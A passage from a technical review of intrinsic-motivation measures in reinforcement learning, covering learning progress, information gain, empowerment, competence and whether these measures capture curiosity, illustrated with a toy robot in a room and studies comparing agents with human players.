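In a second experiment, a robot dog lay on a baby's play mat with one toy it could bite and another it could hit. The researchers also ran 200 simulations based on data from the real robot. In every simulation, the robot went through a period of repeatedly biting the toy it could bite, and in 78% it went through a period of repeatedly hitting the other. Nobody had programmed either action as a goal. The robot usually tried biting or hitting in the wrong places before it found the right toy.

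The researchers simplified the problem by having the robot maximise only its next reward and by using toys on a mat that returned to their original state after every action, which the glass cabinet would not do.

### Thousands of goals, and forgetting

Learning progress can also measure skill, using success rates instead of prediction errors. An agent with its own goals can then practise those where its success rate is changing fastest, but estimating this for many goals takes a lot of computation. Gaven, Carta and colleagues (2025) studied collections of 25,000 to 100,000 goals in *MAGELLAN*. Testing each of 25,000 goals once per 1,000 training episodes would take 1.25 million test episodes in a run of 50,000, or 25 times as many as the training. Recording only the results of normal practice would add no episodes, but the agent would practise each goal only twice on average, and the records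 would miss any improvement that carried over from similar goals.

MAGELLAN estimates success from the wording of the goal. The agent is a small language model, which turns the goal into a list of numbers. A further network uses these numbers to estimate the agent's chance of success. Similar goals have similar numbers, so the result of one attempt updates the estimates for many goals. The program also keeps earlier versions of the estimator, and calculates

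learning progress = |estimated success now − estimated success earlier|

Gaven and colleagues tested this in a text game about picking up objects, growing plants and raising animals. The available objects made 80% of the goals impossible, and only 0.1% of the goals involved carnivores, the hardest category. Over 500,000 episodes with 25,000 goals, the agent with MAGELLAN reached a success rate of at least 90% in every category. No other method did so without human experts first sorting the goals into groups. On goals the agent had never practised, MAGELLAN's estimates were off by 0.11 on average, compared with 0.53 for a method that kept a separate record for each goal. MAGELLAN's error on carnivore goals was 0.30.

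The game is deterministic, so an impossible goal fails every time and shows no progress. A goal that occasionally succeeded by luck would be a harder test, partly because the formula uses an absolute value. For the screen, the signed difference between ten-trial windows averages zero, but the absolute difference averages 0.077. An absolute measure based directly on such windows would reward noise indefinitely. MAGELLAN's estimator learns from many attempts at once, which should reduce this effect.

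The absolute value is meant to detect forgetting. If the robot neglects the puzzle box and its error rises from 0.1 back to 0.7, absolute progress gives a reward of 0.6 for the decline and another 0.6 for relearning. With a signed measure, the two changes cancel out unless the designer sets negative rewards to zero. The absolute value is useful for deciding what to practise because it draws attention to forgotten skills. It is misleading as a measure of motivation because an agent that kept forgetting and relearning one puzzle could score as highly as an agent that kept mastering new ones.

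Most of these methods also use past progress to predict future progress. If an activity takes long practice before any improvement appears, it looks the same as an impossible one until the improvement begins.

### Learning Progress Monitoring

*Beyond Noisy-TVs* proposes a method called Learning Progress Monitoring, which has no regions and uses two networks. One predicts the next observation. The other, called the error model, estimates how large the error would have been before the first network's latest update. The reward is

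reward = estimated old error − actual new error

Each error is the logarithm of the mean squared error, so halving the mean squared error always earns the same reward, whatever its starting value. If the next observation is pure noise, the update does not reduce the error on average, so the average reward is zero.

A simpler design would save the old network and run it on the same observation. The paper proves that comparing with a single earlier model can produce a negative reward even when the agent has gained information, and that using an expected error avoids this. It also proves that the reward is at least the information gain divided by a constant, and that the reward is zero exactly when the gain is zero. This is weaker than the paper's description of the reward as a "monotone indicator" of information gain, because a large reward could still accompany a small gain. The proofs assume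 that the noise follows the same bell curve everywhere.

The first experiment used images of handwritten digits. One image always led to itself, while another led to a random digit. The rewards for both fell to zero after about 150 steps. An earlier method, which subtracts an estimate of the noise from the prediction error, took about 400 steps.

The researchers then measured exploration in a three-room maze with 2,176 possible positions. In one version, a wall showed random pixels. In another, standing still replaced the agent's view with a random photograph, so the agent could trigger the noise itself. Learning Progress Monitoring covered the most positions in both, averaging 1,434 and 1,340 over ten runs. A method that rewards distance from places already visited did best in the maze without noise.

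The drawback of this robustness is clearer in a test with a car in a valley. The researchers divided the car's possible positions and speeds into 100 cells and counted how many each agent visited. Without noise, Learning Progress Monitoring covered 76.5%, less than four of the six other methods did. When the agent could replace its observations with random numbers, its coverage fell to 67.0%, which was still the highest of any method. Pathak's curiosity module fell from 90.9% to 12.8%, and an agent rewarded for disagreement among several models fell from 91.2% to 61.0%. With only five runs per method, the difference between 67.0% and 61.0% is uncertain, but the large drop in the curiosity module's coverage is clear.

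The method did best in four of six Atari games in which the agent could also trigger random photographs. On Montezuma's Revenge, it began to score within 20 million steps, while the other methods needed at least 40 million to reach comparable scores. The agent's intrinsic reward had been falling as it ran out of things to learn, and rose sharply when the agent reached a new part of the game.

### Conditional Information Gain

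Joseph, Fechner and colleagues (2026), in *CIG*, consider how to reward information gain when an agent plans ahead. Their agent uses its world model to imagine about 15 steps at a time. If each step earned a separate reward, a plan to stay at one unfamiliar junction could earn the same reward 15 times, although the agent would learn most of what it could on the first visit. The information gain of a whole plan avoids this, because it is a sum in which each step counts only for what it adds:

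total gain = sum over all steps t of (gain from step t, given past experience and steps 1 to t − 1)

The agent can't calculate its exact beliefs, so Conditional Information Gain approximates them with five networks. All five learn from the same data, but they start with different random weights. Disagreement among their predictions suggests that the agent has something to learn. If an outcome is random, the networks should eventually all predict the same average, and the disagreement disappears. The reward for each step is

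reward = log(disagreement + noise allowance − disagreement already covered by earlier steps)

Suppose the first step has a disagreement of 1 and the noise allowance is 0.1, so the amount inside the logarithm is 1.1. If the second step involves exactly the same disagreement, the formula subtracts 1/1.1 from 1.1, which leaves 0.19. If the second step's disagreement is the same size but unrelated to the first, the amount stays at 1.1.

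Joseph and colleagues compared seven methods on 12 tasks, with five runs each and no extrinsic reward. In five of the tasks, the agent could trigger noise in the form of unpredictable colour changes. In three grid games, an action that was useless for the task changed the colours of the floor or an orb. In a maze, one of a four-legged robot's movement controls changed the colours of the walls, and in a button puzzle, pressing the central button changed the colours of a robot arm.

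In the noisy grid games, five methods, including random network distillation and Pathak's curiosity module, almost never succeeded. Only Conditional Information Gain and Plan2Explore, an older method that uses the same five networks but scores each step separately, still succeeded regularly. Conditional Information Gain did better than Plan2Explore in all three games. The two methods differ only in how they calculate the reward, so its better results must come from the new formula.

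The researchers describe both methods as immune to this noise by design, but that is strictly true only with unlimited data, because networks trained on few examples can still make different predictions about noise. Plan2Explore explored less of the maze when noise was available, while Conditional Information Gain covered nearly as much as it did without noise.

The new method was not always best. In one grid game without noise, an agent rewarded for visiting varied situations succeeded about twice as often. In the noisy button puzzle, another method performed best, for reasons the researchers could not explain. Long plans are also a problem because part of the calculation grows with the cube of the number of steps, so a plan ten times as long would make that part take 1,000 times as much work.

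### Learning things that do not matter

All these measures reward learning whether or not the knowledge is useful. Suppose the screen played the same recording of 1,000 random patterns in a loop. The robot could gain up to 4,000 bits by memorising it. Learning which switch position turns on the lamp would gain it only 1 bit, but would probably be more useful. Schmidhuber assumes that better explanations of the past can only help with later tasks, "ignoring the possibility that curiosity may actually be harmful".

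Learning progress gives the robot little reason to break the cabinet, because one push cannot fill two windows of ten trials. But this protection is accidental. A shelf of 40 glasses would give the robot enough trials to get better at predicting how hard it must push to break one, so learning progress could reward it for breaking them.

With information gain, a single push is enough. If the robot knows nothing about glass, the first push has an expected gain of 0.279 bits, the same as the first flip of the lamp's switch. The lamp's expected gain soon falls, but the cabinet's stays the same until the robot pushes it. A robot that has already seen 98 similar cabinets break would expect only 0.006 bits. It would probably leave this one alone for much longer, but only because it could already predict the result.

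## Empowerment and competence

The measures described so far reward an agent for what it encounters or learns. Empowerment measures what an agent could do from its present situation, even if it has nothing left to learn there. *Keep Your Options Open* (Klyubin, Polani and Nehaniv, 2008) compares the sugar around a bacterium, a chimpanzee's social status and the money in a person's bank account. Each gives the organism more options, and empowerment is an attempt to count options in a way that applies to any body in any surroundings.

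### Actions as messages

The definition treats the agent's surroundings as a communication channel, like a telephone line. The agent sends a message by choosing an action and receives it by observing what happens. Mutual information measures how much of the message gets through. It is the average reduction in uncertainty about the observation, S, that comes from knowing the action, A:

I(A; S) = H(S) − H(S | A)

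H(S) is the entropy of the observation, and H(S | A) is the entropy that remains for someone who knows the action. The result depends on how often the agent picks each action. Channel capacity is the highest mutual information that any mixture of actions can achieve, and empowerment is the capacity of the channel from actions to later observations:

empowerment = maximum of I(A; S) over all ways of choosing A

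A can be a single action or a sequence of n actions. If it is a sequence, S is the observation that follows the last action.

For the robot in the room, the values for one action on one object are:

| Object | H(S), in bits | H(S \| A), in bits | Empowerment, in bits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lamp | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Screen | 4 | 4 | 0 |
| Open puzzle box | 2 | 0 | 2 |
| Intact cabinet | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Broken cabinet | 0 | 0 | 0 |

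The robot can turn the lamp on or off, which gives it 1 bit of empowerment. The screen's patterns have 4 bits of entropy, but knowing the robot's actions doesn't help predict them, so it has no empowerment there. Choosing one of the four tools in the open box gives 2 bits. The robot can push the cabinet and break its glass or leave it intact, but once the glass is broken, every action has the same result, so its empowerment over the cabinet is zero.

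When nothing is random, empowerment is the base-2 logarithm of the number of outcomes the agent can bring about and tell apart. Otherwise, calculating it requires finding the best mixture of actions. If a push broke the cabinet only half the time, the best mixture would be to push 40% of the time, which gives 0.32 bits. The maximum can also be far higher than what random behaviour would achieve. If only one of the robot's 100 possible movements worked the lamp's switch, choosing among them at random would give 0.08 bits instead of 1.

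Unlike the count bonus, empowerment gives the robot a reason to leave the cabinet alone. With enough steps to set everything, the robot can put the lamp, the tools and the cabinet into 2 × 4 × 2 = 16 combinations, or 4 bits. Breaking the cabinet leaves 8 combinations, or 3 bits. The cabinet and the lamp each contribute one bit, although the owner presumably doesn't value them equally. If the robot had to break the cabinet to reach the four tools, it could gain more options than it lost.

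### Having options and using them

The mixture of actions that achieves the maximum is used only to score a situation. An empowered robot need not act that way, and may never touch the tools. Garg, Myers and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Empowerment from Offline Data for Intrinsically Motivated Exploration*, call the maximum "potential" empowerment, and the mutual information under an agent's actual policy "effective" empowerment. A robot that always picks up the same tool has 2 bits of potential empowerment and 0 bits of effective empowerment, while one that picks up all four equally often has 2 bits of both.

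Song, Gore and Kleiman-Weiner (2025), in *Estimating the Empowerment of Language Model Agents*, measured effective empowerment in agents built on large language models. Their program converts the text of each observation and action into a list of numbers, then estimates how much knowing an agent's current action, as well as its current observation, improves predictions of its future. In simple text games, where the researchers could also calculate the true values, the estimates had a rank correlation of 0.80 to 0.94 with those values. The program also handled paraphrases, such as two descriptions of the same position on a grid, which mislead methods that count each wording as a separate situation.

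Song and colleagues found that agents with higher effective empowerment tended to perform better on tasks, and they propose it as a test of general capability that needs no set goals. Part of the reason is mathematical, since effective empowerment sets a lower limit on the average reward if rewards are spread uniformly over situations. But the measure depends on varied behaviour, so an expert agent that always took the same best action in a given situation would score 0. The researchers avoided this by giving their agents varied goals, though they did not give these goals to the estimator.

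### Horizons and sensors

Empowerment depends on the horizon, the number of steps the calculation looks ahead. Suppose the cabinet contained three ornaments that the robot could reach only by breaking the glass, after which it could hold one of them or none. With a horizon of one step, the intact cabinet offers two outcomes (1 bit) and the broken one offers four (2 bits), so breaking the glass increases the robot's empowerment. With a horizon of two steps, the intact cabinet offers five outcomes (2.3 bits), because the robot can leave it whole or break it and then hold one ornament or none, while the broken cabinet still offers four. The robot would then leave the glass alone, since it could still break it later.

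Very long horizons cause a different problem, because they can give every state the same empowerment. *Empowerment* (Salge, Glackin and Polani, 2013) describes a simulated maze of 100 squares in which an agent can move in four directions or stay put. With a five-step horizon, empowerment ranges from 3.46 bits, where the agent can reach 11 squares including its own, to 5.52 bits, where it can reach 46. With a 100-step horizon, the agent can reach every square from every other, so empowerment is 6.6 bits everywhere and the agent has no reason to prefer any square. Salge and colleagues call this the "Tragedy of the Greek Gods", since beings that can do anything have no reason to choose one option over another.

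Counting only the last observation also hides differences in control. A second lamp might have a switch that jams after the robot's first choice of on or off. The robot can leave either lamp lit or dark, so its empowerment is 1 bit with both, at any horizon. But over five steps it can produce 32 sequences with the ordinary lamp and only two with the one that jams. *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence* (2022) raises an objection of this kind, and also criticises the arbitrary choice of horizon. One solution is to measure the information in the whole sequence of observations, as Magrans de Abril and Kanai (2018) did in *A unified strategy for implementing curiosity and empowerment driven reinforcement learning*.

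Another choice is whether the agent may react to what happens between its actions. *Plasticity as the Mirror of Empowerment* (2025) distinguishes the original "open-loop" definition, in which the agent fixes all its actions in advance, from a "closed-loop" one that allows feedback. Suppose that between the robot's two actions, a child flips the lamp's switch with probability one half. The robot has no control over whether the lamp ends up lit if it must choose both actions beforehand, but it has 1 bit of control if it can look at the lamp before its second action. *Goal Revelation as a Bridge Between Information-Theoretic Empowerment and Capability-Based Human Power* (2026), which concerns the empowerment of people, notes that the closed-loop value for the whole sequence is never smaller than the open-loop one.

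Empowerment depends on an agent's sensors as much as on its actions. In an experiment that Salge and colleagues describe, an agent moved around a grid with a box in the middle. When the agent could push the box, empowerment was highest near the box if the agent could see where it was, and the same everywhere if it could not. When the box was immovable, it got in the agent's way, so empowerment was lower nearby whether or not the agent could see it. By the same reasoning, if the robot's camera could not see the cabinet, breaking it would not reduce the robot's empowerment.

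The robot also needs to know the current state of the room. If it has no idea whether the lamp is on, it can't predict the result of flipping the switch, and its empowerment over the lamp is 0. Designers can direct an agent's attention by choosing its sensors. *Multi-Agent Empowerment and Emergence of Complex Behavior in Groups* (2026) includes a setting that selects which parts of the future count, such as the agent's position.

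### Estimating empowerment

The number of action sequences grows exponentially with the horizon. With five possible actions, there are 3,125 sequences of five steps and almost 10 million of ten. When outcomes are random, the usual method, the Blahut–Arimoto algorithm, has to repeatedly adjust the probability of every sequence until it finds the best mixture. For deterministic worlds, Salge and colleagues tried random sequences and counted the different outcomes. This is much faster but tends to underestimate empowerment, because it misses outcomes that few sequences lead to. An outcome with a probability of 0.01 has only a 63% chance of appearing in 100 tries.

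Continuous actions need further assumptions. A robot arm with perfect sensors that could stop at any point would have infinitely many distinguishable outcomes, and therefore infinite empowerment, so researchers add noise. *C-STEP* (2026) adds a small random disturbance to the outcome. Halving the disturbance raises the scores by 1 bit for each dimension of the outcome, but *C-STEP* argues that its size does not affect which situations score highest. *A Unified Framework for Empowerment and Predictive Control* (2026) also treats the effects of small changes in the actions as linear, which reduces the search for the best mixture of actions to a standard calculation.

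Garg and colleagues avoid listing actions by training a policy with 50 numbered skills. Their program uses records of another agent's behaviour to estimate where each skill would lead, and adjusts the skills to make their futures easier to tell apart. They estimate empowerment as the mutual information between the skill's number and a future situation, so the estimate can't exceed log₂ 50, or about 5.6 bits.

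Nobody can calculate the true empowerment in these continuous environments, so Garg and colleagues checked whether the estimates made sense. In a maze, the estimates were highest at the two junctions, were low in dead ends, and fell sharply at the entrances of teleporters that sent the agent to a random exit. When a simulated four-legged robot kicked a ball away, its estimated empowerment dropped sharply, then rose as it walked back to the ball. Four older estimators, adapted to work from the same records, did not produce comparable maps. One gave its highest possible value almost everywhere, and another gave values with virtually no upper limit.

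The estimates also depend on the agent's world model. A robot that has not learned how the lamp works predicts the same result whether or not it flips the switch, so it calculates an empowerment of 0 and has no reason to find out more. Salge and colleagues warn that an agent could avoid an unexplored area because it models what it has not yet learned as noise, even though exploring the area would increase its empowerment in the long run. Even with a good model, an agent rewarded for empowerment may stay where it has the most options. To prevent this, Garg and colleagues based their exploration bonus on the highest empowerment anywhere along the agent's route, so that moving on did not lower the bonus.

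### Competence progress

Competence progress is learning progress in an agent's ability to reach its goals. *Active Learning of Inverse Models with Intrinsically Motivated Goal Exploration in Robots* (2013) scores each attempt by how close the robot came to its goal, typically as minus the squared distance, with 0 for success. For a group of similar goals, the robot then compares the two halves of a window of recent attempts:

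competence progress = |sum of scores in older half − sum in newer half| / number of attempts

Suppose the robot tries 20 times to open the puzzle box and scores 0 for each success and −1 for each failure. It succeeds twice in the first ten attempts and seven times in the last ten. Its scores for the two halves total −8 and −3, so its competence progress is 5/20, or 0.25.

Empowerment describes an agent's situation, while competence progress describes a period of its learning. The lamp gives the robot 1 bit of empowerment for as long as the lamp works, but no competence progress once the robot has mastered the switch. Damage can also lower empowerment while raising competence progress. Suppose the robot succeeds ten times at its goal of keeping the cabinet whole, then breaks the glass and fails the next ten times. Its empowerment over the cabinet falls from 1 bit to 0, but its competence progress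 rises to 10/20, or 0.5, twice the value for learning to open the box.

This happens because the formula, like MAGELLAN's, uses an absolute value to send the robot back to skills it has lost. That makes sense for a skill the robot can relearn, but practice can't restore the cabinet.

### The need for competence

In Ryan and Deci's self-determination theory, "competence" is also the name of a need, one of the basic needs behind intrinsic motivation. *Towards a Formal Theory of the Need for Competence* (Lintunen, Ady and colleagues, 2025) starts from an earlier analysis of the theory's texts, which found four meanings of the word, and matches each meaning to reward formulas from reinforcement learning. The table gives an example for each meaning and the reward a robot would receive for turning on a lamp when it has already mastered doing so.

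| Meaning of competence | Example of a reward | Reward for a mastered lamp |
|---|---|---|
| Effectance: seeing that one's actions cause changes | Size of the change, divided by the square root of the number of visits to the new situation | Falls with repetition |
| Skill use: exercising an ability | How clearly the situation reveals which skill the agent is using | Stays high |
| Task performance: doing well at a chosen task | Minus the distance from the goal | Highest possible |
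| Capacity growth: gaining or improving skills | Change in the success rate | Zero |

The hundredth time the robot turns on the lamp, its reward for effectance is a tenth of what it was the first time, its reward for performance is as high as ever, and its reward for growth has disappeared. Whether flipping the switch satisfies a need for competence therefore depends on whether competence means effectance, performance, or growth.

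Some meanings of competence overlap. Lintunen and colleagues find that learning progress can represent finding an opportunity to use a skill, performing at a suitable level of difficulty, or improving a skill. They find no clear relation among effectance, performing well at a chosen task, and adding new skills. Empowerment appears mainly under skill use, in a system that selects skills by how much control those skills have given the agent in similar situations.

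The comparison also reveals assumptions that the psychological theory leaves unstated. For example, an agent motivated by effectance must be able to tell the changes it causes from those that would have happened anyway. Lintunen and colleagues matched the formulas to the theory by argument, and they call for experiments to test whether the formulas describe what motivates people.

### Combining empowerment with curiosity

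An agent that seeks only empowerment may never learn enough to discover its options, but one that seeks only knowledge may do things that leave it with fewer options. Mantiuk and colleagues, who use empowerment as their measure of competence, tested whether seeking both helps. Their simulated agent started in a corner of a grid, behind a narrow gap between walls and lava. Stepping into lava killed the agent and ended the episode, and ice made it slide unpredictably. The quickest way to a large area on the far side was across the ice.

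The researchers first used an agent with a hand-made encoding. They rewarded it for novelty, information gain, one-step empowerment, or information gain combined with empowerment, and ran each version five times for 10,000 steps. The agent rewarded for information gain discovered most of the grid, but it often died because it kept returning to the ice and slid into the lava. The agent rewarded for empowerment never left its starting position and never died. Adding the two rewards gave the best ratio of places discovered to deaths. That agent explored most of the grid and avoided the ice once it learned that it could not control its movements there.

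The second agent, Dreamer, learned its own encoding from images. With empowerment alone, it explored its starting room but did not get through the gap. The combined reward again helped, though less clearly. Mantiuk and colleagues then trained Dreamer without extrinsic rewards in four simpler kinds of environment, and tested it with extrinsic rewards in new layouts. Novelty and information gain worked better in predictable environments, and empowerment worked better in random ones. Combined rewards generally did at least as well as either reward alone.

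Dreamer's rewards are only loose versions of the measures they are named after. For empowerment, the researchers assumed that Dreamer acted at random, because finding the best mixture of actions would have taken too much computation. This assumption can give far less than the true capacity. Dreamer's information gain measures how much an image changes the agent's beliefs about its current situation, rather than about how the world works, and it need not fade with experience. For the screen in the robot's room, it would stay at 4 bits per look if the encoding distinguished all 16 patterns. This may explain why Dreamer became fixated on randomly moving walls when rewarded for information gain, a result that Mantiuk and colleagues describe as contrary to what theory would suggest.

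## Do the measures capture what they are named after?

A count bonus clearly measures how often an agent has been somewhere. When researchers call the bonus "curiosity", they make a more contestable claim about its construct validity, the degree to which a measure captures the property it is named after.

Psychologists developed ways to check whether a measure captures what it is named after when the property, such as anxiety, cannot be observed directly. A questionnaire about anxiety might instead measure how willing people are to complain. Psychologists cannot compare the scores with anxiety itself, so they look at how the scores relate to other things. In a convergent test, the scores should agree with other measures of anxiety. In a discriminant test, they should not agree too closely with measures of something else, such as willingness to complain. In a predictive test, they should predict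 what anxious people would be expected to do, such as avoid a public speech.

### Agreement among the measures

In the room with four objects, each measure implies that a curious robot should be drawn to a different one. Surprisal is highest for the screen, the count bonus for the unbroken cabinet, learning progress for the puzzle box while the robot is still improving, and empowerment for the open box with its four tools. The measures fail the convergent test if all four are supposed to measure curiosity, and if they measure different things, at most one of them measures curiosity.

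*Merits of Curiosity* (Gruaz, Modirshanechi and colleagues, 2025), a simulation study in the journal *Open Mind*, compared six intrinsic rewards by calculating each one at every step as an agent wandered at random through artificial environments. Four were novelty, surprise, information gain and empowerment. The fifth, the maximum occupancy principle, combines surprise with a reward for varied actions. The sixth, successor-predecessor intrinsic exploration, favours rare situations and the bottlenecks that lead to isolated areas.

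Surprise and information gain had a correlation of at least 0.87 while the agent was still learning, so a discriminant test would show them as almost the same measure. But agents that sought surprise ended up spending much of their time in a room where actions had random results, while agents that sought information gain explored widely until their reward ran out and then acted more or less at random. Gruaz and colleagues explain that both rewards are high for untried actions and low for familiar, predictable ones, which make up much of a random walk. The rewards differ for familiar actions with random results, and an agent that learns from its reward will find such actions and repeat them. Two scores can therefore agree closely on a record of past behaviour and still lead to different behaviour when used as rewards, which matters for the studies below that rely on correlations.

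### The circularity argument

There is a more basic reason why an agent's score on a formula says little about its curiosity:

1. Training changes an agent's policy to increase the reward it can expect.
2. If a formula supplies the reward, successful training raises the agent's score on that formula.
3. This happens whatever the formula measures. An agent rewarded for looking at blue objects would get a high score for blueness.
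4. A high score therefore shows that the training worked, not that the agent is curious.
5. To show that it is curious, researchers need an outside criterion, some sign of curiosity that does not come from the formula.
6. Every outside criterion rests on assumptions about what curiosity is, or what it is for.

In a room with a screen showing random patterns, a robot that trains on surprisal gets its highest score by watching the screen. If that score measured curiosity, a robot that watched the patterns forever would be as curious as a robot in that room can be.

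In *Evaluating Agents without Rewards*, Matusch, Ba and Hafner (2020) measured how varied the observations of several game-playing agents were. In most games, agents trained only on a curiosity bonus scored highest. They write that this was "to be expected" because the bonuses were themselves a form of the same measure.

The second step has exceptions, though, because an agent can train on a quantity and still score poorly on a measure with the same name. Lidayan, Du and colleagues (2025), in *Intrinsically-Motivated Humans and Agents in Open-World Exploration*, trained one agent to seek varied situations and then measured how varied its situations were. It scored lower than the two other trained agents, one of which had only an extrinsic reward. The training formula estimated variety in an abstract encoding, while the researchers measured it in a simpler description of the game, and doing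 well on one doesn't guarantee doing well on the other.

An agent can also get a high score without any training. In the study by Matusch and colleagues, an agent that pressed buttons at random had the highest empowerment of any agent in Breakout, a game where the player hits a ball with a paddle, because nearly every action moves the paddle. In Minecraft, it also had the most varied observations and the highest information gain, probably because turning the camera at random produces many different images. These exceptions strengthen the argument's conclusion, since a high score may not even show that an agent was trying to get one.

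### Task score

The most common outside criterion is how well an agent does at a task. Using it assumes that curiosity exists to help with something else and that the chosen task needs it.

For years, the most popular task for testing curiosity bonuses was Montezuma's Revenge, on which they produced large improvements. In *On Bonus-Based Exploration Methods in the Arcade Learning Environment*, Ali Taïga, Fedus and colleagues (2021) suspected that some of the improvement came from better learning algorithms and longer training. They tested four bonuses with the same learning algorithm and the same 200 million frames of play: two pseudo-counts with different density models, random network distillation, and Pathak's curiosity module. They compared these with an agent without a bonus that usually took the action it estimated to be best and occasionally took a random one.

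The bonuses helped on Montezuma's Revenge, where agents using random network distillation or either version of pseudo-counts averaged close to 5,000 points and the agent without a bonus did poorly. Random network distillation, the newer method, did no better than pseudo-counts. On six other games that researchers had classed as hard to explore, there was no visible difference between agents with and without a bonus, except on Gravitar, where the agent without a bonus, which explored by taking random actions, did clearly better. After 50 million frames, it averaged 1,148 points, while the agents with a bonus averaged between 636 and 991.

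Across all 60 games, the bonuses raised scores on some and lowered them about as much on others. One kind of pseudo-count raised the score on Seaquest from 4,916 to 19,228 after 50 million frames, but cut the score on Robotank from 62 to 5. Choosing the settings on five other games instead of Montezuma's Revenge gave similar overall results. Training for a billion frames did not help on the hard games either, except with random network distillation on Montezuma's Revenge. Ali Taïga and colleagues suggest that their learning algorithm may already provide some of the bonuses' benefit, because it replays rare but important events more often than ordinary ones.

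*Reward Structure Shapes the Interaction Between Episodic Exploration and Neural Memory* (2026) also finds that the benefit of exploration bonuses depends on the task. It combined two exploration bonuses with several kinds of memory network. On a task with penalties for falling, agents without a bonus stayed in a safe area and never discovered the reward. With either bonus, agents left the safe area, but they also fell more often. On a memory task, success depended on the type of network, and adding a bonus made no difference. Making the bonus's weight 3.3 times as large destroyed performance completely.

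That last result shows a problem with using task scores to judge a formula for intrinsic reward. The agent used the same formula at both weights, so the failure is evidence about β, the weight in the sum of the two rewards, and not about whether the formula captures curiosity. A bonus that never fades can also lower the score even when it works as intended. *On Efficient Bayesian Exploration in Model-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2025) points out that such a bonus changes what the agent is trying to maximise and may lead it away from the best policy for the task.

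An agent may also explore a lot but score few points. In Matusch and colleagues' study, the agent with the most varied observations in Montezuma's Revenge was trained on random network distillation alone. It scored about 5% as many points per step as an agent trained on both that bonus and the game's reward. Its low score is weak evidence that it was less curious, because it wasn't trained to score points.

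### Likeness to people

Curiosity is a human trait, so it seems natural to ask whether agents that score high on measures of it behave like people. Matusch and colleagues tested this with seven agents. One did nothing, one acted at random, and one trained on the game's reward. The other four used random network distillation or Pathak's curiosity module, each with and without the game's reward. All seven played Breakout, Seaquest and Montezuma's Revenge for 100 million frames each, and five of them did a wood-collecting task in Minecraft for 12 million. In total, there were 26 agent-environment pairs and more than two billion time steps.

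The researchers calculated each measure afterwards, from the record of an agent's whole lifetime. They did not train new agents on the measures, which avoids some of the circularity. To make the calculations practical, they shrank every image to an 8×8 grid of grey pixels with four brightness levels, and treated images with matching grids as the same. Input entropy was the average of the novelty formula, −log p(s), over the agent's lifetime. They calculated information gain from counts of transitions between images, and measured effective empowerment over one step.

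For likeness to people, they used recordings of human players and an overlap index:

human similarity = distinct images that both the agent and the people met / distinct images that either met

The table gives the correlations over all 26 pairs. Its last column uses a different index of similarity, the Jensen–Shannon divergence.

| Measure | Correlation with task reward | Correlation with human similarity | The same, with the other index |
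|---|---|---|---|
| Input entropy | 0.54 | 0.89 | 0.77 |
| Information gain | 0.49 | 0.79 | 0.67 |
| Empowerment | 0.41 | 0.66 | 0.66 |
| Task reward | 1.00 | 0.67 | 0.26 |

All three intrinsic measures are more closely related to how closely an agent's behavior resembles that of human players than to task reward. Input entropy and information gain are also better guides to this resemblance than task reward is, while empowerment is about as good. Matusch and colleagues recommend intrinsic measures over task rewards for designing agents that behave like human players.

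One reason for caution is that each cell of the 8×8 grid covers roughly 20 by 26 pixels of the original Atari screen. The player and other important objects remain visible in the examples shown, but situations that differ in a small but crucial detail can become identical. Minecraft has the opposite problem, because turning the camera produces a new image even if nothing of interest has changed.

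The overlap index ignores the order of events, the players' actions and how often each image appeared, so an image seen for one frame counts as much as one seen for an hour. The human recordings contained about 250,000 frames per Atari game, against 100 million for each agent, so an agent that encountered every image in the human recordings would still score low if it also encountered many others. The most humanlike agents had an overlap of only 3.5% in Breakout, 1.2% in Montezuma's Revenge, 0.4% in Seaquest and 0.004% in Minecraft. The correlations therefore compare agents that were all very unlike people by this standard.

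The sample is also small despite the two billion time steps, since the 26 pairs involve only seven agents and four environments. One of the agents does nothing, so it encounters few images and scores close to zero on nearly everything, which raises the correlations. Without that agent, the correlation between input entropy and human similarity, recalculated from the published values, falls from 0.96 to 0.80 in Breakout, from 0.89 to 0.62 in Seaquest and from 0.83 to 0.05 in Montezuma's Revenge. (The published similarities for Minecraft have too few digits for a useful check.) With only six agents per game, these figures are imprecise, but much of the correlation in Montezuma's Revenge seems to come from the difference between the agents that play and the one that doesn't.

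The result for information gain also depends on the formula. The usual version, which updates a Dirichlet distribution with every transition, correlated at −0.36 with human similarity and −0.44 with task reward. The figure of 0.79 comes from a version that counts each distinct transition only once. Matusch and colleagues defend this version on the grounds that their environments are nearly deterministic, so seeing a transition again teaches the agent little. The argument is sensible, but two formulas called "information gain" can still produce opposite results on the same data.

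### People and agents in an open world

Lidayan and colleagues avoided some of these problems by making their own recordings of people, in conditions meant to encourage curiosity. They used Crafter, a simplified Minecraft-style game in which players gather materials, make tools and fight monsters. The study had 24 adults and 26 children (average age about nine) play for up to 20 minutes. The players knew what the buttons did, but the researchers gave them no objective and showed them no score.

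The researchers compared them with three kinds of agent, each trained 13 times for a million steps. One sought varied situations, another had a bonus based on random network distillation, and the third had an extrinsic reward for staying alive and unlocking achievements, such as making a pickaxe. Adults did better than both intrinsically motivated agents on every measure of exploration, including the share of achievements unlocked and the share of the map visited. The agents needed over 100 times as much experience to reach similar results. The agent with the extrinsic reward also did better than the other two on most measures.

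People with higher entropy and empowerment unlocked more achievements. Information gain showed no such relationship, perhaps because a player can gain plenty of information by trying every action everywhere, even though most actions have no effect. The finding on information gain is not very stable, since an earlier version of the study, *What can AI Learn from Human Exploration?*, reported a significant positive correlation. It also conflicts with the ranking from the Atari games and Minecraft, where information gain did better than empowerment.

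Part of the agreement with entropy and empowerment may come from how Lidayan and colleagues defined them. Their description of a situation included everything in the player's inventory, so making a pickaxe both unlocked an achievement and created new situations, which tends to raise the entropy. Total empowerment was a sum over all the situations a player had met, so it also tends to grow as a player gets further in the game. The researchers acknowledge that their results are sensitive to how situations are described, and that the sample is small.

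Even a sound correlation would not show that people seek entropy or empowerment, because they might pursue goals and meet varied situations as a side effect. The recordings offer slight evidence for this. Among ten children who talked to themselves enough to analyse, those who spent more of their talk on goals, such as "I need meat!", unlocked many more achievements per game (a correlation of 0.8). Asking questions aloud had no such relationship with achievements.

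### Learning progress in people

Experiments on learning progress come closer to testing what drives people, because they look at what people choose next. In *Humans monitor learning progress in curiosity-driven exploration*, Ten, Kaushik and colleagues (2021) gave 382 people a game with four families of monsters. On each turn, a player picked a family, guessed which of two foods one of its members liked and found out whether the guess was right. Three families followed rules of increasing difficulty. In the fourth, the food was random, much like the patterns on the robot's screen. After some practice with each family, players made 250 free choices.

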